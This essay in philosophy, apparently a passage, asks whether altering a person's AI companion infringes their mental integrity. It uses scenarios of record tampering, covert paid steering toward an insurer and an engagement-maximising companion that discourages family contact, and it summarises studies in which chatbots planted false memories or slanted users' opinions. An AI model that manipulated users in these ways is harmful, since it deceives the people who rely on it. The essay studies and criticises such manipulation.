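- A *scaffold* is necessary in some form, but another would do. Heinrichs puts Otto's notebook here because he could use photographs, or tattoos like the man in the film *Memento*.
- An aid that nothing else can replace comes closest to having the protection of a brain. Heinrichs imagines a hearing implant that doctors fit early in life and cannot replace later. Tampering with it would hurt the person as much as tampering with a natural inner ear.

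Heinrichs uses "replaceable" to mean replaceable with the technology that exists now, so the moral importance of an aid can change as technology does. It would be wrong to take a blind man's cane today, but the cane may matter much less once he can have an artificial retina that works better.

On this ranking, Ruth's companion is probably a scaffold, since she could move to a competitor or go back to a filing cabinet. Its contents are harder to replace, because a competitor couldn't tell her whether Daniel had repaid the loan unless somebody gave it the record. Her bank could tell her, but she would have to think to ask.

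John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), agrees with much of what Heinrichs says but doubts that replaceability should matter so much. Tampering is a good reason for this doubt, because a backup helps only someone who knows they have lost something. Ruth doesn't know, so the correct record could sit on the company's backup server for years without helping her.

A change isn't permissible just because it can be undone, either. Suppose a clinic kept a perfect copy of everyone's memories and could restore any of them in a minute. Someone who erased Inga's memory of her wedding would do less harm than they would today, but she would still have grounds to complain, even if the clinic restored it before she woke up. The outsider in the unread entry case similarly put the original record back at five in the morning. So replaceability affects how much harm tampering does, but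 it gives little reason to think the right doesn't apply.

### Borrowed value

Heinrichs also argues that a device never has moral value of its own. Otto's notebook matters only because Otto does. A gaming mouse would hardly become more important if someone implanted it in a player's head. The player's brain tissue is important because it belongs to a being who can be happy and suffer.

Heinrichs is right about the notebook, but this doesn't weaken the integrity premise, because the right to mental integrity belongs to Ruth, not to her companion. If a stranger secretly reprogrammed the implanted mouse so that the player kept losing, the player would be the one with a complaint, though a fairly minor one, because losing at a computer game is a minor matter. How serious it is to alter a device seems to depend largely on what the person uses it for.

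Heinrichs also distinguishes outside aids that do a job the brain would otherwise do from those that do a job the brain can't do alone. He thinks parity is more plausible for the first kind, such as Otto's notebook. The loan record is also of the first kind, because Ruth could have remembered the repayment herself. But her memory and judgment could never compare forty insurance policies in a few seconds, as the companion does, so it is harder to say which change to her brain would be equivalent to secretly altering the companion's advice.

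### Pain, the body and consciousness

Brain tissue, like a notebook, feels no pain when it is damaged, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of patients who are awake. Lucien's housemate caused him no pain either. Pain explains much of what is wrong with hitting people, but it can't explain what is wrong with secretly altering their minds.

A more important difference is that changing someone's brain can also infringe a separate right over the body, as Heinrichs agrees with Tesink and colleagues. The outsider who edits Ruth's record leaves her body alone, so altering a brain is normally worse. Levy's principle allows for this because it compares cases in which other things are equal, and surgery affects the body while a changed database entry does not. But if defenders of parity treat every difference between a brain and a device as one of these "other things", the principle will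 apply to no real case.

According to Tesink and colleagues, DeMarco and Ford also point out that consciousness is located inside the head. But Ruth isn't conscious of most of what she believes. If only changes to consciousness could wrong her, a surgeon who erased her memory of her mother's face while she slept would not wrong her until she next tried to picture it, which seems false.

Consciousness does affect how much an intruder can do. Someone with access to Ruth's brain could terrify her within seconds, or take away her wish to see her brother. Someone with access to her companion can change only what it stores and says, and she feels nothing until she reads or hears the result. This is a good reason to guard brains more carefully, though it doesn't show that devices need no protection.

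Tom Buller's objection would do more damage to the integrity premise. According to Tesink and colleagues, he accepts that minds may extend beyond the body but argues that the body's boundary still matters morally, because the person, whom we have to respect, is closely tied to bodily sensation. On this view, someone who tears a page out of Otto's notebook alters Otto's mind without touching Otto himself. In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) links the alarm about devices that could read or manipulate brains to our ordinary idea of the mind as private and "inside".

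Buller's view fits the way most people would react to a torn notebook. It is less clear why a memory in the brain should count as part of the person even when they aren't feeling or thinking about it, while a record that does the same job should not. If the reason is only that the memory is in the body, then a right over the body should be enough to protect it, but Douglas's stories about Lucien suggested that it wouldn't be. Buller could reply that the mind needs its own protection, but only within the body, which is also Douglas's fallback position. This is coherent, but it limits the right by location without further justification.

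Capriati asks whether we would accept the same legal consequences for someone who manipulates a mind through torture and someone who does it by altering a device. Hardly anyone would, but torture also involves agony and terror, so we learn little from this comparison about whether it matters if the change is made inside or outside the head. A fairer comparison is between painlessly changing Ruth's brain overnight and changing her record overnight. Changing her brain still seems worse, but by a much smaller margin.

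In another of Capriati's examples, a climber is on top of a mountain when night falls. Her phone has recorded the whole route, but her own memory of it is hazy. She might well rather lose that memory than have the phone die. Yet most people would be much more disturbed by someone reading her thoughts than by someone reading the data on her phone. So usefulness can't be what makes thoughts special, and Ruth's dependence on her companion doesn't prove that its records deserve the same protection as her thoughts.

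That example concerns reading, but tampering is different. If somebody secretly changed the route on the phone, the climber could walk off a cliff. The usefulness of something is a good guide to how dangerous it is to falsify, even though it is a poor guide to how much privacy it deserves.

### Assault or property damage?

In an earlier post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), Danaher discusses losing data to a computer virus. He writes that most people would call this an offence against his property, but to him it felt like a personal assault. If we decided he was right, it is not obvious what would follow.

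Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, presents Carter and Palermos with a dilemma. "Extended assault" may be only a new label. If a laptop counts as part of a person, then damaging it counts as assault, but we learn nothing new about how wrong the damage is. Alternatively, the label may be meant to show that the act is more serious than we thought. This assumes that the right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage, which Ruiz Rivera thinks is a mistake.

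Examples that support Ruiz Rivera are easy to find. Shoving someone in a queue is assault and burning a novelist's only manuscript is property damage, but the novelist suffers a far greater wrong. Calling an act an assault therefore doesn't make it more serious than every act of property damage.

The argument about tampering faces the same dilemma. If we say the outsider infringed Ruth's right to mental integrity, a critic can ask whether that is a new name for fraud and hacking, or whether it assumes that wrongs against the mind are always worse than other wrongs. They are not always worse, since slipping someone a drug that cheers them up for ten minutes is less serious than emptying their bank account.

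But a new label can matter without making an act more serious, because it can change who has a claim against whom. Ruth doesn't own her companion; the software and servers belong to the company or its suppliers. If only property were at stake, the outsider would have wronged the company, and the company could rewrite Ruth's records without wronging her. A right over her own mind would belong to Ruth and would hold against the company too. This matters most in the paid steering, update and silent correction cases, where the company makes the change.

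Ruth may have other claims against the company, such as a claim not to be deceived, so this reply doesn't prove that she needs a right over the companion. But it shows that Ruiz Rivera's dilemma leaves out something the extended view could add.

### Choosing a theory of mind for its moral results

Some philosophers propose choosing between the extended and embedded views on moral grounds, since experiments can't decide between them. Vold argues that the extended view protects people better. It also gives more credit to people who think with the help of aids.

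One of her examples, taken from work by Zoe Drayson and Andy Clark, concerns people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis. These patients lived alone, although they scored so badly on standard memory tests that they should have been in full-time care. Researchers who visited their homes found labels and pictures on the walls, notes about what to do and when, and books for recording new events. On the extended view, moving such a patient to a hospital is like inflicting new brain damage.

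Caroline King gives another example, Dana, who has a learning disability. Dana can't compare her options in her head, but she makes decisions as well as anyone when she can lay them out in a diagram. King and Vold think the embedded view forces us to say that Dana herself is less capable than other people, while the extended view lets us give her full credit.

Vold reports a difficulty with the argument from protection. Levy conceded that weak parity lets a supporter of the embedded view protect notebooks and other aids just as well. Drayson and Clark reply that people who regard these aids as mere scaffolding are less likely to protect them. That is a prediction about behavior that psychologists could test. If it is true, it would be a reason to encourage people to believe in extended minds, but not evidence that minds extend.

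Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza say that if metaphysics can't settle the dispute, "our moral preferences might guide our choice" (quoted in Cassinadri and Fasoli's 2023 paper *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*). They add that we can take the view that seems ethically preferable as a description of how things are, even though we can't be certain it is correct.

Cassinadri and Fasoli call this way of arguing the "extended cognition moral narrative" and reject it. They compare it to the naturalistic fallacy in reverse, because Farina and Lavazza infer how things are from how they ought to be. Cassinadri and Fasoli also complain that nobody who uses this method has tried to justify it.

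Cassinadri and Fasoli also argue that the moral advantages don't come from the extended view itself. The embedded view belittles Dana only if we already think that people who need help to do something are worth less than people who can do it alone, an assumption they call ableist. Without it, a supporter of the embedded view can, without belittling Dana, say that she uses a tool skilfully.

Cassinadri and Fasoli compare Dana with an imaginary classmate, Ava, who has the same disability but hands all her planning and decisions over to ChatGPT. If we treat both as extended minds and look only at the results, we have to give them the same credit. But Dana organises and interprets her own diagrams, while ChatGPT does nearly all of Ava's work. Cassinadri and Fasoli think that the extended view, used in this way, hides this difference. Ruth is somewhere between the two, since she keeps her own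 records but takes advice without checking it. To judge how much an insurer has interfered with her decisions, we would need to know which parts of them she makes herself.

Cassinadri and Fasoli are right that this is a bad way to find out where minds end. It might be better for everyone if farm animals felt no pain, but that gives us no reason to think that they don't. Levy's argument from success, which Vold reports, is not much stronger. He argues that if the extended mind thesis were false, it would not yield successful strategies, such as helping addicts by changing their surroundings. But false ideas can yield successful strategies too. Sailors steered accurately for centuries by imagining that the stars turned around the Earth. Someone who holds the embedded view can also advise an addict to change their surroundings.

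Capriati argues in the opposite direction. Palermos's view implies that tampering with a device is as serious as manipulating a mind, which seems absurd, so Capriati suggests we reconsider whether minds extend. But this implication follows only if we add strong parity to the extended mind thesis, and we could reject strong parity and keep the thesis. Heinrichs concludes more generally that neither the claim that minds extend nor its denial is enough to support an ethical conclusion.

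If there were no fact about where the mind ends, it would be more reasonable to decide the question on moral grounds. We could then draw the boundary wherever it served people best, as with the legal definition of death. But someone who counted the companion as part of Ruth's mind because tampering with it seemed wrong would be arguing in a circle if they then used that claim to show that tampering is wrong. The circle is most obvious in the unread entry case, where the change had no other effect on Ruth.

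## Which changes to a companion count as interference?

Even if Ruth's companion is part of her mind and deserves much the same protection as her memory, some changes to it may not wrong her. Repairing her tetanus record, for example, looks more like a favour than an intrusion. The alteration premise therefore needs a test that separates interference from harmless changes.

### Implanting and erasing

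Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, proposes a test for minds with parts outside the body. He writes about freedom of thought, and in particular the right not to have one's thoughts or opinions manipulated. He describes two ways of violating it:

- **Acquisition manipulation** means causing a person to acquire a belief, desire or similar attitude that is not autonomous.
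- **Eradication manipulation** means causing a person to lose an autonomous attitude in a way that bypasses their own faculties. The attitude may disappear, weaken or stop having its usual effects.

Carter adopts the philosopher Al Mele's view that an attitude is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their faculties and also can't easily give it up or weaken it. Someone who believes a liar has usually considered what the liar said and can drop the belief when the truth comes out, so an ordinary lie does not meet both conditions. Carter claims only that his conditions are enough for a violation, so a change that fails to meet them may still be one.

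In the planted entry case, the outsider replaced a true record with a false one. The false record is hard to judge by Carter's test. It bypassed Ruth's faculties, but she would give up the false belief if her bank showed her Daniel's payments. She can therefore give it up easily if we ask what she would do when challenged, but not if we ask what she is likely to do when she has no reason to check. The removal of the true record is simpler, because Carter does not require that the victim be unable to get a lost belief back. Ruth judged for herself, on the evening Daniel repaid her, that the loan was settled, and the outsider removed that belief without her knowledge. This removal is enough for the planted entry case to meet the test. The unread entry case also meets it, although a five-hour loss that affects nothing may be too small to count as significant.

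Carter illustrates the test with an updated version of the Otto thought experiment, in which Otto has a brain implant, the Memory-Pro, that keeps his calendar in online storage. Carter chose implants because they make the issues sharper, but he thinks the same manipulation is possible through a smartphone. When an automatic update adds public holidays to Otto's calendar without telling him, Carter says it violates his freedom of thought, even though the dates are correct and useful. The example doesn't obviously meet Carter's conditions, since Otto could presumably stop believing that Monday was a holiday if he found the banks open.

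In another case, an update deletes whatever an algorithm classifies as clutter, such as cancelled plans and old weather, and the company doesn't properly explain how the algorithm works. Carter counts this as eradication manipulation. Some companies already merge, condense and discard old entries without telling the user, so on his view routine housekeeping can be manipulation. Inga also forgets things without choosing to, but that isn't anyone's decision, whereas a company decides what its software deletes and can explain the rule. A user who understood the rule and accepted it would have used her own judgment.

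Carter's last case is less convincing. A newer implant suggests connections between things Otto has stored, which accidentally prevents insights he would have had if he had set a problem aside. Carter treats these insights as eradicated, but Otto never had them. By this reasoning, a companion could manipulate its user just by answering quickly.

### Repairs the user would want

A rule that forbids adding correct holidays may also forbid fixing mistakes. Clowes and colleagues consider the rule that nobody may intervene in a person's mind, extended or not, without that person's express prior consent. Their counterexample, adapted from Clark, is a display that supplies its user with facts and figures about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that produces wrong answers in some situations, and fixes it. If the display is part of the user's mind, the manufacturer has changed what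 she believes without asking her. But she relies on the display because she expects it to be accurate, and Clowes and colleagues suggest that leaving the bug unfixed might be as wrong as a malicious edit.

They doubt that notifying the user would help, because she would have no reason to object. The manufacturer would also need to know how to contact her, and they think her mental privacy is best protected if it knows nothing about her. This second reason doesn't apply to Ruth, because the company already has her account and three years of her confidences. A message the next time she opened the app would give it no new information about her.

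Telling Ruth about the correction would also be useful to her. Suppose that while the wrong date was in her records, she cut her hand on a rusty hinge and told a nurse that her last tetanus jab was in 2021, and the nurse sent her home without a booster. By correcting the record without telling her, the company leaves Ruth with no way of knowing that she misinformed the nurse.

Good intentions don't settle whether the correction was permissible, since Lucien's housemate also meant well. The cases differ because Ruth asked the software to keep her records, while Lucien never asked anyone to manage his mood. If Ruth supplied the true date herself, restoring it carries out her instructions. Carter's test gives the same result, because the false date got into her records without any judgment on her part. Deleting it erases no autonomous belief, and the true date is the one she had endorsed.

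A change can be interference even if the new entry is accurate. Suppose Ruth had misremembered the year and told the companion 2021, and the company corrected the entry from a pharmacy's records. She would get the same booster, but the company would have replaced a belief she had formed herself. It should show her the pharmacy's record and let her decide. If it could correct her entries without asking, it could also overwrite her account of a quarrel with Daniel whenever it thought she had remembered it wrongly.

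The silent correction therefore doesn't infringe Ruth's right to mental integrity, as long as it restores what she entered. The company also failed by not telling her, but that is a separate issue. The basketball fan's case differs slightly because she never endorsed the individual facts. She chose a source and wanted it to be right, so corrections to it are part of what she asked for.

### Updates and the value of a click

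Vold and Hernández-Orallo's rule that manufacturers may not update an AI extender without informed consent would cause trouble even for careful companies. Clowes and colleagues point out that an app often depends on online services that other companies run. When those services change, the app has to change too, and it may stop working for a user who refuses the update. Manufacturers also have to fix security holes. A company that waited for every user's consent would leave some companions open to outsiders like the one who altered Ruth's records.

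A company also can't tell which of its users have made the product part of their minds. To find out, it would have to study how much each person relied on it and whether they checked its answers, which would invade the privacy that the rule is partly meant to protect. It could avoid this by treating every user's stored records as part of that user's mind. This would be fairly easy because each record belongs to one user, but protecting the model in the same way would be harder because all the users share it.

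A user can agree to an update and still be manipulated by it, so companies can't defend an update just by saying, as they usually do, that users accepted the terms of service. In another of Carter's cases, the Memory-Pro's maker gives Otto an impossibly short time to decide on an update. He opts in on good faith, and the device starts inserting suggestions, such as news of late opening hours for Black Friday or a new documentary. Soon he can't tell which plans are his own and which came from the algorithm. Carter thinks this is still manipulation, because the company gave Otto no suitable opportunity to use his judgment.

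When Ruth signed up three years ago, she had as long as she liked to read the terms, but they could not include specifics about a model that did not yet exist. Her agreement still covers maintenance that any user would expect, including security fixes and the repair of damaged entries. Similarly, a patient who consents to an operation also consents to the stitches, but not to the removal of a second organ.

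The lack of consent would still matter only if the update interfered with her mind. Her records are the same word for word. Carter's test covers particular beliefs and desires, and he leaves open whether someone could violate the right by altering a person's faculties or dispositions but not their beliefs. Clowes and colleagues illustrate this kind of change with Anna, an architect who thinks through her designs using a particular software package. If the software changed radically, she might work less well and come to doubt abilities she had thought of as her own.

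Ruth has less to relearn, because she talks to her companion in plain English. The new model is brisker and recommends written agreements over patience, but these are changes to its advice, which was always a weak candidate for being part of her mind.

An update could do more damage without altering any record. When the makers of Digital Andy cut the texts into longer sections, the search stopped finding information about Clark's cat. If a new version of Ruth's companion could no longer find the record of Daniel's repayment, a belief she had endorsed would stop having its usual effects, and Carter would call that eradication. Companies can test for this by automatically asking the old and new versions the same factual questions and comparing the answers. The update in Ruth's case would pass because the same entries still come up, so it doesn't infringe her right to mental integrity. The company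 should still have told her about it somewhere she would notice.

### A bias that was there from the start

In the paid steering case, the company also leaves Ruth's records unchanged, but this time it has something to hide. Carter discusses the science-fiction series *Almost Human*, in which holograms aim personalised advertisements at people in the street. He thinks these advertisements are not acquisition manipulation, because they nudge people without causing them to accept anything.

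Ruth is more exposed than someone walking past a hologram because she accepts what her companion tells her without checking and doesn't know that an insurer has paid for the recommendation. But she hears the recommendation before acting on it, and she would probably reconsider if she learned about the deal. So under Carter's test, the steering doesn't clearly count as implanting a preference in her.

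Timing also poses a problem. Tampering means changing a companion, and the company changed the instructions of Ruth's companion after she had used it for three years. Suppose Omar signs up a week after the deal and gets the same recommendation. Nobody has altered his companion, which has favoured the insurer since the day he got it. If the wrong lies in altering part of a user's mind, the company has wronged Ruth but not Omar, although it has hidden the same fact from both and makes the same money from each.

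Ruth's companion earned her trust by giving her honest answers, and the company then exploited that trust. This makes its treatment of her a worse betrayal, but Omar still has a complaint.

A defender of the extended mind can explain Omar's complaint by how the companion became part of his mind. *Hacking the extended mind* (Zebrowski, 2019) draws on the computer security expert Paul Syverson's description of a kind of gaslighting for computers, in which an adversary gets a system to treat an outside component as its own. If minds extend into devices, Zebrowski argues, they face this threat too. On this account, the company wrongs Omar by getting him to rely on something as his own when it works for someone else. A surgeon who implanted a memory chip with a secret commercial bias would similarly wrong the patient, even if nobody altered the chip afterward, because the patient agreed to a different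 device.

This shows that a company could infringe the right to mental integrity without tampering. But it risks condemning every trusted source with a bias. A language model might favour famous insurers because they appear more often in the text it learned from, and nobody would have tricked Omar into accepting that bias. The paid deal is different because the company knows about the bias, profits from it and conceals it from people who would want to know. Those facts would make the steering wrong whether or not the companion was part of anyone's mind. Paid steering is therefore tampering in Ruth's case but not in Omar's, and it is wrong in both cases more because of the concealment than because it alters a mind.

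### A removed implant

In the withdrawal case the company conceals nothing, but Ruth loses everything the companion did for her. Something similar happened to Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy from age three. According to the Miami Herald, she was 49 when researchers recruited her in 2010 for a trial of a brain implant made by NeuroVista. Before then she could not go to the supermarket alone. The implant warned her of approaching seizures so she could take medication in time. In a New Yorker article, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she spoke of the device as if it were a partner and said, "We became one."

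In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money. The company would not be able to help if the battery failed, a wire broke or the site became infected, so the device had to come out. The people involved let her keep it for as long as they could.

Cassinadri uses her case to distinguish several harms. Her seizures came back, and she suffered pain and distress. She also lost abilities that she had only with the implant, such as planning her life around the warnings, and could no longer see herself as someone who had them. He compares losing these abilities to an amputation.

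Cassinadri calls the removal unwanted, but a patient may consent to an unwanted operation if keeping the device is dangerous. Her consent is then weak evidence that she gave up any claim to keep it, and so is a user's acceptance of an update if the app will otherwise stop working.

It is also hard to say who interfered with her, since the surgeons acted to keep her safe and NeuroVista ran out of money. The same difficulty arises whenever a company closes a service. A right against interference requires other people to leave something alone, whereas the company stops doing something. On the extended view, however, the activity it stops may be part of its user's remembering.

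Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then develops a version that could help millions of people, but it can't afford to maintain the prototype as well. Weighing the consequences might justify withdrawing the prototype from the early users, while a strict duty to them might forbid withdrawing it at all. Neither answer is satisfactory. The strict duty would be most burdensome for companies whose products people depend on most, and it couldn't help the customers of a company that had gone bankrupt.

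It is better to ask what the company must do before it closes. Ruth has a month's notice, so she can ask the companion about the things that matter most, check the answers and write them down. Because she uses her own judgment in doing this, an announced closure does not bypass her faculties as an overnight deletion would. But notice helps only if there is something to move to. Leggett had warning but no replacement device. Ruth can give her file to a competing companion, which could search several thousand entries as easily as the old one did.

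The closure doesn't infringe Ruth's right to mental integrity, because the company gave her enough time and a file that other software can read. If it had withheld or scrambled the file, the company would have cut her off from beliefs it could easily have preserved.

### Replika, GPT-4o and a change of owner

A file can't preserve the companion's manner, which matters more to people who treat a companion as a friend. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, discuss what happened when Replika's makers removed certain intimate interactions from the app in 2023. Users felt loss and mourned, although the service was still running.

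Kelly and colleagues call such a system "zombie AI" when it remains available but its personality or responsiveness has changed substantially. They classify discontinuations by whether the developer planned them and whether users had notice and time to prepare. They call a planned change that users aren't told about "silent discontinuation". Ruth's update probably belongs here, because the notice was on a web page she never saw. Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering a service off gradually where possible, explaining why it is ending, and arranging human help for users at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts. They present some of the dangers, such as addiction-like use, as hypotheses, not established findings.

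The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 raised the same issue on a larger scale. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT users still chose the model, but *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* puts the number affected at an estimated 800,000. It argues that critics treated these users' objections as symptoms of unhealthy dependence, although by their own accounts the users were not confused about what they had been talking to and had lost something that mattered to them.

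Neither reaction shows that the companions were part of their users' minds. People mourn friends and pets without thinking of them as parts of themselves. But the grief is good evidence of harm, and a company can owe people warning and help because it is about to harm them. Both changes were closer to Ruth's update than to her withdrawal, since the service continued and users missed the way their companions used to respond.

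When a company sells its companion service to another firm, the sale changes who is able to tamper with the companion. The sale itself is not tampering, because it need not alter anything the companion stores, says or does.

If Otto keeps his notebook overnight in a locked drawer at a shop, and the shop is sold that night, his beliefs are the same in the morning, but a stranger has the key. Otto agreed to trust the old shopkeeper, and that agreement probably doesn't cover whoever pays the most for the shop.

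Even if some of the records are parts of people's minds, selling the service is more like selling a house with a tenant living in it than like selling thoughts. The buyer of the house acquires the building but has no right to rearrange the tenant's furniture. The buyer of the service could likewise acquire the servers along with a duty to leave users' records as they are. The sale would amount to a withdrawal of the service for any users whose accounts it left out.

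### When the companion works against its user

A companion may also harm its user without anyone altering it or taking it away, by working as its makers intended. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn in *AI Extenders* that systems that study people's behaviour to find the most effective ways of influencing them could degenerate into surveillance and manipulation. Clowes and colleagues imagine a milder case, in which someone decides to stop ordering takeaways but their AI extender still predicts that they want them. It sends special offers and pictures of chicken, and eventually a pizza nobody ordered. The person finds it harder to change because the system keeps acting on a record of their old habits.

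Suppose the company that runs Ruth's companion adjusts it to maximise the time she spends talking to it, and it starts giving her reasons to put off Daniel's visits. If the companion counts as part of her mind, a rule against altering her mind without her consent would now protect the version that is harming her. She might even refuse a repair on the companion's advice.

Cassinadri credits Biber and Capasso with first raising the problem of devices that harm their users. Earlier arguments for extending the right to mental integrity to devices, including one he made with Ienca, had not considered this possibility. Biber and Capasso also warned against relying only on tests of whether a tool is part of someone's thinking, because what deserves protection is a moral question.

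Cassinadri proposes dividing the right into two layers. The first protects the person, as a living organism, from harmful influences that bypass their reasoning, including those from their own devices. The second protects the devices from interference that alters how they work. When the two conflict, the first takes priority. Like Heinrichs, he holds that a device matters only because of its user, so manipulating the user weakens the case for protecting the device.

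The second layer does not cover every device that is closely connected to someone's thinking. Another woman in Leggett's trial, known as patient S, had the same kind of implant. She had always avoided thinking of herself as epileptic, and the warnings made her feel sick all the time and as if she had no control over what she would do. Cassinadri concludes that a device counts as part of the self only if the person feels it to be part of them and can judge whether it serves their aims and values.

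Ruth probably meets the first of these conditions, but the secret deal with the insurer prevents her from judging whether the companion serves her aims. Even if the companion therefore loses the protection of the second layer, the first layer still protects Ruth herself from its influence if that influence bypasses her reasoning and harms her. The company therefore can't escape the right simply by hiding what it does. But the policy she bought was a decent one, so the steering may not be harmful enough to qualify.

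Putting the organism first may seem to contradict the parity principle, which says that location should not matter, but Cassinadri can reply that he gives priority to the person because the device's value depends on the person's. This reply works in most cases, but a person's biological impulses can conflict with a device they have chosen. A gambler might set up a companion to talk him out of betting and be grateful for it every morning. If he craves a bet at midnight, the companion reflects his considered values better than the craving does. The two layers handle this case only because they protect people from influences to which they haven't given informed consent, and he consented to the companion.

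The layers also don't determine who may step in. If Daniel believed the companion was turning his sister against him and secretly edited its instructions to make it speak well of him, he would be doing what the outsider did, though with a better excuse. The company, by contrast, can stop its own manipulation without anyone's permission. It should then tell Ruth what it had been doing, so that she can reconsider the visits she cancelled.

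### Who answers for what Ruth does

In the planted entry case, Ruth's refusal to help Daniel harmed him as well as her. Clowes and colleagues ask who is responsible when someone acts through a faulty extension of their mind. In their example, Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. On the embedded view, the developer seems mainly responsible, because Janet used an opaque tool. On the extended view, the system is part of her decision-making machinery, so the biased decisions look like her own. Anna's case also suggests that responsibility lies with the user, since most people would credit her rather than the software's makers for her buildings.

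But people are not responsible for everything that happens in their minds. If a surgeon secretly gave Inga a false memory that Daniel had cheated her, nobody would blame her for refusing him a loan. Carter's account of autonomy helps explain why. An attitude that bypassed a person's faculties and that they can't shed is not properly attributable to them, because it doesn't reveal their character, just as being pushed into someone doesn't show hostility. So the extended view doesn't make Ruth answerable for the outsider's edit. The outsider is answerable for it, both to her and to Daniel.

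Telakivi and colleagues go further and argue that a faulty extender can prevent someone from being a responsible agent in some area of life. They describe Jari, who buys a device to improve his memory. It sometimes supplies vivid images of events that never happened, and he comes to base his moral decisions on a false history of the people around him. They think the designer may be responsible in some cases and the user in others, depending partly on whether the user chose the device and understood its risks.

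Telakivi and colleagues notice that we readily count a device as part of the agent when it helps someone act well, but tend to see it as obstructing the agent when it misleads them. They accept this difference because whether a device helps a person think and whether it belongs to the person as a moral agent are separate questions. The danger is that people will take credit for what their companions do well and deny responsibility for what they do badly. Janet could review a sample of the system's decisions, and if she never does, she bears part of the blame, whether or not the system is part of her mind.

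How much checking we can expect of Ruth depends on what she is about to do. She had no reason to doubt the record when Daniel asked for a deposit, and she was entitled to turn him down even if he had repaid her. If she then told the whole family that he was a cheat, she should have checked her bank statements first, because such an accusation calls for more care than a private refusal. The same would be true if she had relied on her own memory instead of the record.

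## Can the wrong be explained without the extended mind?

Someone who thinks that Ruth's mind stops at her skull can still say that the outsider in the planted entry case wronged her. On this rival account, tampering is wrong because of what it does to the mind in the user's head. In this case, the outsider gave Ruth a false belief about her brother through a source she had good reason to trust.

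### Forgery and betrayal

Ruth has never heard of the outsider, so the outsider can't have betrayed her. Their tampering is closer to forging a letter from her oldest friend, which would work only because the friend has been honest for years. But the company invited Ruth to rely on the companion and makes money from people who do. When it takes the insurer's money and tells her nothing, it betrays a trust it asked for.

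If a neighbour told Ruth that Daniel had never repaid her, she could ask how the neighbour knew. If she asks her companion how it knows, it will answer that she told it. By planting the entry, the outsider has forged a statement from Ruth herself, and people rarely question a note they think they wrote. So the rival account can explain why the planted entry seems worse than a neighbour's lie with the same content, without counting the record as part of her mind.

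The rival account also covers people the extended account leaves out. A user who checks her companion's answers may have no extended mind to invade, but a forger who alters her records is still trying to deceive her. Under the rival account, Omar, who signed up after the insurance deal, has much the same complaint as Ruth.

This would matter less if changing what an AI system tells people had little effect on what they believe or remember. Researchers have been testing this effect since at least 2023.

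### The robbers' car

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for showing that a question's wording can distort a witness's memory. A control group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera at the spot where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model and was instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them.

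In the test that followed, the people who had talked to the language model misremembered 36.4% of the false details as true, compared with 26.8% for the scripted chatbot, 21.6% for the form and 10.8% for the control group. A week later, the language model group's rate was 36.8%, so its false memories had not faded. But the control group's rate had risen to 20.4% with no interviewer to mislead it, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 26 percentage points to about 16.

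*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and chatbots were honest and half contained false points. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the misleading summary had an effect small enough to be due to chance. He also notes that the researchers tested participants' memory immediately, on subjects that had no personal meaning for them, such as elections in Thailand. Each group had only 36 people.

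An altered record can have a similar effect without any conversation. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people looked at images and later saw versions that AI had edited or turned into videos. Videos made from edited images produced about twice as many false recollections as the unedited images did, even though the participants had seen the originals.

It is hard to say whether Ruth would be more or less prone to false memories than the participants. In the robbery experiment, people who were less used to chatbots formed more false memories, which suggests that her three years of experience might protect her a little. But the participants had watched the robbery minutes earlier, whereas Ruth has not thought about the loan for two years and has hardly any memory left for the false entry to contradict.

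### Help with a slant

The paid steering case is about advice, but the nearest experiments on slanted help are about writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and the assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

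*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing while an assistant offered to finish their sentences with phrases in favour of such testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the view the assistant's suggestions favoured than the opinions of people who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. A third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

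In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and then had them write about subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Again their views moved towards the assistant's. Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias before they started nor telling them just afterwards reduced the shift.

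The researchers measured this effect only in the short term, so its duration is unknown. They also could not say what caused it. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just written, or the assistant's points may have been freshest in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analyses 1,290 writing sessions, offers part of an explanation. An assistant in favour of social media kept suggesting topics such as global connections and access to news, while a critical one kept suggesting addiction and bullying. The writers took up different topics accordingly.

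Ruth's companion could favour the insurer in the same way without lying. It would only have to mention the low monthly payment and leave out how long the company takes to settle a claim.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden aim

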